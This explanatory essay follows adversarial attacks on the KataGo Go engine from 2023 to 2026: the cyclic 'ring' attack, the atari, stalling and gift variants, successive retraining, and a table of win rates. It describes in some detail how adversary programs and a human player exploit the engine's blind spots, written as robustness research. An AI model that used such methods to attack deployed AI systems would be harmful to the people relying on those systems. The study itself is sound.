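In February 2023, Wu wrote in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that most of KataGo's improvement was in positions shortly before the ring's capture. He warned that KataGo was probably still exploitable, because an attacker could make the capture inevitable much earlier. He expected the learning to "propagate backward" to earlier positions over the following months.

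Suppose Black must defend a ring now or lose it in ten moves. If the network rates the ring as safe right up to the capture, the search has to look all ten moves ahead to find the danger. Once the network can recognise a lost ring two moves before the capture, looking eight moves ahead is enough. The network can then learn from what the search finds and recognise a lost ring a little earlier in the next round.

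One Online-Go post, again apparently Wu's, traces how the network learned a move that kills a ring with a fairly large eye. The first sign of learning came about 22 networks into the training. Presumably the network first had to learn what follows the move: filling the ring's liberties, playing back inside the eye after Black captures three stones there, and judging the ring as killable throughout. The search needed about 5,000 visits to find the move with one network and about 500 with the next.

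In another position, a user reported that the policy's probability for the correct move had risen from 2% to 7.8% over three successive networks. If nothing else changes, this increase means the search first tries the move after about one-fifteenth as many visits. By the formula given earlier, the search first tries a move when 1.1 × P × √N is large enough to make up for how much worse the move looks than the best one, so the number of visits needed is proportional to 1/P². When the network overlooks several moves in a row, the search needs these extra visits at each of them, and even 10 million may not be enough.

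Wu also tracked the network's progress on a set of test positions. The policy improved on many of them, though some were harder to learn. The value estimates improved more slowly. One chart showed positions where the cyclic group should live and the winning chance should be above 90%, but the network's estimates were "still all over the place". Many had dropped sharply partway through the training. Wu thought the network had "over-learned" that cyclic groups die, and that further training might correct this.

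A user in the thread recognised the gap between policy and value from solving Go problems, where you often know which move must be right if any move works, but not whether it works. The drop suggests that the network first learned something cruder than how to count a ring's liberties. Rating all rings as less safe would improve its judgement of the vulnerable ones but worsen it on these positions.

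After two months, the network's predictions had changed dramatically in many cyclic positions and were still improving with each new network. These quick gains supported the data-scarcity half of Wu's explanation, since they suggested that such positions had been very rare in training before. That inference is reasonable, but Wu chose the added positions to show the problem, so they were probably also more instructive than most natural rings. The gains are good evidence that useful examples had been scarce, but we can't tell from them whether a convolutional network needs more such examples than another design would.

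### New attacks on the retrained networks

The researchers first tested a network from May 2023. Without search, it beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games, whereas the 2022 network had lost every game. They then trained the adversary for another 168 million steps against the new network. The adversary began building its rings in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner, and won 47% of 400 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

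By December 2023, KataGo had done more than twice as much training on cyclic positions. After further training, the adversary won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes one of these wins. KataGo had loosely surrounded the adversary's stones by move 98. It missed its last chance to save the surrounding ring at move 210 and lost it at move 217.

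Wu added positions from the researchers' new attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. The researchers then trained an adversary that made a larger, oblong ring, and it won 56% of games against a May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | original | 1 (no search) | 5.9% |
| May 2023 | retrained, ring at the side | 4,096 | 47% |
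| May 2023 | retrained, ring at the side | 100,000 | 17.5% (40 games) |
| December 2023 | retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | retrained again | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | retrained, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

The adversaries were different, so these figures don't show that KataGo got worse between December and May. The training seems to have made KataGo harder to attack. The original adversary won 72% of its games against the 2022 network even at 10 million visits, and none of the later adversaries did as well, even at far lower visit counts. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's own summary of the work, concludes that the December network was harder to attack but that its defences were "still incomplete". However, a beginner can learn to defend a ring, and all the networks in the table were far stronger than any human at 4,096 visits.

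Pelrine could still carry out the exploit by hand, though the first new version took much more work. In May 2024, after more than 20 failed attempts, Pelrine beat the December network at 512 visits. The earlier attempts failed because KataGo detected the danger in time. In the winning game, Pelrine threatened to cut off and capture a tail of stones attached to the ring while also filling the ring's liberties. KataGo gave up the tail, then had one more chance to save the ring but played elsewhere. The larger ring was easier to use, and in July Pelrine beat the same network with it at 4,096 visits after only two failures.

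### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu had suggested that KataGo might have progressed slowly because only a few games in a thousand started with a ring. Similarly, an amateur who studies one kind of Go problem and then doesn't see it for several hundred games may miss it when it comes up again looking slightly different.

Tseng and colleagues used much more training against the attack. They started from the 2022 network and trained it against the original adversary until the network's win rate stopped improving. Then they trained the adversary against the improved network, and repeated the cycle for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of the network's training games were against the latest adversary, and the rest were ordinary self-play.

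The network quickly learned to beat each adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, but it rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries were weak players. After the ninth round, the researchers trained the adversary once more, and it won 42% of games against the final network at 65,536 visits. The adversary had used 26% as much computing in total as the network.

They also trained two adversaries that had played no part in the nine rounds. *Iterated adversarial training*, the project's page on the experiment, describes both:

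- The "atari" adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Atari is the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move, and this adversary leaves many of its own like that while KataGo's ring takes shape. It used less than 5% as much computing as the network.
- The "stalling" adversary passes for the first few moves. It won 91.5% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. Changing one of KataGo's settings for passing stops it, but the researchers think they would then simply have found another adversary.

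More search therefore protected this network well against the two new adversaries, but not against the one from the main series. That adversary had a long head start, so its 42% is probably a better indication of what the network still gets wrong.

Every adversary in the experiment used a cyclic attack. The rings differed in size, position and especially the stones inside them, though those stones hardly affect how difficult a ring is for a human to defend. Each network could still beat the earlier adversaries, probably because its training data still included games from all the previous rounds. A LessWrong commenter had earlier suggested that a network might instead learn the danger of rings in one corner, then forget it while learning about the next corner. The networks didn't forget in this way, but they didn't learn enough from the rings in their training to handle new ones.

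### Wu's reply: too many kinds of ring

In June 2024 a LessWrong reader asked whether the new attacks all exploited the same fault. Wu, who had given the researchers feedback on a draft, replied that the atari attack was still a cyclic attack, as was the one that beat the vision transformer. Wu didn't think the particular version mattered much. Once an adversary finds one that works, it has little reason to look for others, so which version it settles on is somewhat arbitrary.

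Wu's explanation was that the number of possible cyclic fights is "combinatorically large". The ring may have a large eye, a small one or none. The stones inside may be alive, dead or unsettled. The ring's connections may be solid or loose. The ring may be racing an outside group, making its own eyes, or both. Those four features allow 54 combinations, before counting the size of the ring, the liberties of each group, or any kos.

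Ordinary capturing races are as varied as those involving cyclic groups, and some are hard even for professionals. But self-play explores ordinary races reasonably well, and Wu thought too little of what KataGo learns from them carries over to cyclic groups. Each adversary then finds one or two of the many remaining flaws.

Wu had been less sure about this in early 2023. Many of the lines on the test charts rose and fell together, which Wu thought might mean that training was changing a few general concepts in the network. But Wu also pointed out that a ring changes even which shapes count as eyes, so one insight might not be enough. The later attacks fit better with the view that one insight was not enough.

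Tseng and colleagues, like Wu, think that self-play rarely reaches the positions that would expose the error, and that training on some rings teaches KataGo too little about others. They differ mostly in emphasis. Wu starts from how many cases there are and how little learning carries over between them, while Tseng and colleagues also question whether self-play is the right way to find the cases. They suggest training a program against a varied population of opponents, which might discover cyclic attacks without anyone adding positions by hand.

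They also think that training on enough different attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely, since defending against any one known attack takes little computing. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. But if there are as many kinds of ring as Wu suggests, this training could take a very long time unless the program also gets better at generalising.

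### The gift attack

The researchers also found an attack on the December 2023 network that didn't involve rings. It won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but was much less effective when KataGo searched more. In this "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, expecting to capture one in return. The superko rule forbids that recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, so an adversary group that should have died survives.

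Wu said that the gift, unlike the cyclic attack, is a blind spot only two or three moves deep, so search fixes it more easily. He found that the network's predictions in these positions didn't change when the superko rule did. The same shape is usually harmless in real games, and Wu's best guess was that the network overgeneralises from those games. The researchers still found the mistake strange, because KataGo's input marks moves that superko forbids, and the gift wouldn't help KataGo even without the rule.

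### After May 2024

Nobody seems to have published a comparable attack on a KataGo network from 2025 or 2026, including the new transformers. Shin Jin-seo's handicap win in July 2026 didn't test this weakness. In August 2026, Ke Jie, a Chinese professional with eight world titles, said on a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be hopeless at the game, even when giving them a nine-stone handicap. 三言财经 (2026), a Chinese business outlet, reported the remark in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*. Ke credited people who had set a very weak AI against a strong one and then found that humans could copy the weak one. He seems to be describing the 2023 research and Pelrine's nine-stone win, but the report mentions no games against a current version of KataGo.
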